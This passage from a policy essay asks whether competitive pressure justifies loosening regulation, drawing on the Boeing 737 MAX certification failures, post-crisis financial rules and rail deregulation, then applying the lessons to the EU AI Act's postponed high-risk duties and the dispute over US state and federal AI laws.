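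Competition explains that decision well, but putting new engines on an old aircraft isn't a safety shortcut in itself, since Airbus had done the same. The shortcuts came later, with software called MCAS, which Boeing added because the larger engines made the MAX less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. One of Boeing's engineers raised this as a safety concern in 2015. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a condition he found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers about this result, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

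Competition from Airbus does not seem to have forced Boeing to ignore a sensor that was already on the aircraft. It does help explain why Boeing was keen to avoid simulator training, since airlines would save money if their pilots could switch to the MAX after a short computer course. But Boeing had added to the pressure itself by promising Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training turned out to be necessary. Boeing also wasn't short of money. From 2013 to 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. That money couldn't have made a new design ready in time for American Airlines in 2011, but it could have paid for more testing.

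The FAA didn't catch these problems. In one of its own surveys, 43% of the employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry. After the crash in Indonesia, the FAA estimated that there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix to MCAS, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. An internal FAA draft written between the two crashes had found no breach of the agency's rules, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

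Boeing then adopted the precautions it had avoided. It changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and it recommended simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and bars managers from interfering with their work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical systems.

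This reversal is better evidence against the competition claim than either of the financial ones. Boeing had no agreement with Airbus to reduce competition, and the A320neo was still competing for the same customers. Even so, airlines ordered more than 700 MAX aircraft in 2021, when buying one meant paying for simulator training. Boeing could therefore have afforded these precautions from the beginning. We know less about the cost of the new certification law, because the effects of slower approvals are hard to separate from those of Boeing's many other problems.

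Boeing lost a great deal of business to Airbus, and the crashes caused much more of that loss than the precautions did. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, puts Boeing's losses in the billions. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion, over twice the $7 billion it had saved, on the analyst's figures, by not designing a new aircraft.

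### How long the stricter rules lasted

In all three cases, the government later relaxed some of the rules it had tightened.

| | Loosened | Disaster | Tightened | Partly loosened again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American derivatives | 2000 | 2008 | 2010 | 2014 |
| British bank supervision | 2000 | 2007–08 | 2009–13 | 2023 |
| American aircraft certification | 2018 | 2018–19 | 2020 | 2022 |

In 2014 Congress repealed most of a Dodd-Frank provision that would have made banks move their riskier swaps out of the units that hold insured deposits. The 2020 aviation law required any airliner certified after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing was going to miss that deadline with two versions of the MAX, and its chief executive said he might have to cancel one. Congress lifted the deadline for those aircraft and instead required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

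Governments tightened their rules soon after a disaster, while their rivals were still there. If changes in competition were driving these decisions, governments should have tightened the rules when rivals grew weaker and loosened them when rivals grew stronger. Turner seems to have expected this caution to wear off. In *The Turner Review* he wanted regulators to guard against the return of unreliable ratings on complex securities "once memories fade". Forgetting is one possible explanation for the later loosening. Another is that a legislature that writes rules in the months after a disaster may make some of them too strict, and part of the loosening may just correct that.

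### A deregulation that lasted

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so studying only reversals will make arguments for loosening rules because of competition look very unreliable. To learn how often such arguments are right, a researcher would need a list of all the rules that governments loosened for this reason, including those that drew no attention afterward.

The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let American railways set most of their own prices and made it easier for them to close lines. Its supporters argued that railways couldn't survive competition from trucks under the old rules. The government had controlled railway prices since 1887, when railways often had no competitors. By the 1970s trucks had taken much of their freight, and the railways couldn't change their prices or close unprofitable lines without a slow official process. Several went bankrupt, and others put off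 repairs until trains had to crawl along bad track.

It has lasted for more than 45 years, and most economists consider it a success. Average freight rates, adjusted for inflation, fell by roughly 40% over the following decades. The railways rebuilt their tracks, and the rate of train accidents fell by more than half within ten years. But the railways also cut many jobs, and companies served by only one railway still complain about its prices.

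The Act loosened control over prices and left the safety rules with a separate agency, as Congress had done with airlines two years earlier. The other three reforms loosened supervision of the risks themselves. A railway with more money had good reason to spend some of it on track, because a derailment wrecks its own trains, whereas much of the damage from a failed bank falls on people who never dealt with it. Nobody in 1980 had to predict what competition would do to the railways, because several were already bankrupt, while the Working Group wrote about business that might leave.

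Competition can be a good reason to loosen a rule, especially when the rule concerns prices, when the company bears most of the harm from its own mistakes, and when the competitive loss has already begun. These conditions are useful to check in AI policy, where governments have started to loosen or postpone rules and nobody yet knows how it will turn out.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its most demanding duties for everyday uses of AI apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies that sell these systems must manage the systems' risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee them. Most of the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later.

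In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank whose 2024 report on European competitiveness was very influential, also called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in 2026. The main duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for products begin on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned.

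The duties apply to anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU, which weakens the competition argument. An American company that sells hiring software in France has to meet the same requirements as a French one, so it gains no advantage there. The argument is stronger for companies that use AI. A European bank may have to pay more for its software, or wait longer for it, than a bank in New York. European developers may also be at a disadvantage if they have to meet the rules from their first sale, while American ones can grow at home before they enter Europe.

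The Commission also had a reason unrelated to competition. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that explain in detail how companies can comply, and complying is hard without them.

The EU cited both unfinished standards and competition when it postponed the duties. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, competition will be the main reason left, and the EU should then be able to show what European companies gained from the first delay. If the duties begin on time, the postponement will have been short and done limited harm. For example, a person whom a faulty system rejects for a job in 2027 probably won't find out why, and the later rules won't get them the job.

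### American states and the federal government

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri recounts that the ban's supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump pursued the same goal by executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

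States kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in the same month as Trump's order, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has focused on more ordinary uses of AI. It bars employers from using AI that discriminates against workers and bars AI from acting as a therapist.

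In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI safety tests. Andreessen Horowitz had said the bill would help China. The governor objected mainly that it covered models based on their size rather than how people used them, but he also wrote about protecting the state's lead in AI. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish and report information, with much less required testing. This only partly reversed the veto, because SB 53 is weaker than the bill he had rejected.

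No visible loss has followed so far. By most estimates, American developers are still several months ahead of Chinese ones, and the leading companies kept releasing models in California throughout 2026. This is weak evidence about stricter laws, because reporting an incident takes very little of a developer's time. A law requiring companies to wait 90 days before using a new model in their own research would be a much stronger test of the claim.

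By late 2026 the argument had moved to whether a federal law should replace the state ones. Amodei wants the federal law mostly to set a minimum standard, but other proposals would override much of what the states have done.

The history of derivatives is a reason to be careful about overriding state AI laws. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 took power away from the CFTC and stopped states from applying their gambling laws to swaps. When the market became dangerous, hardly anyone except Congress could respond, and Congress did so almost two years after AIG's rescue. A postponed rule stays on the books with a new date. But if Congress overrides the state AI laws without passing a strong law of its own, every later correction will have to go through Congress, however quickly the technology changes.
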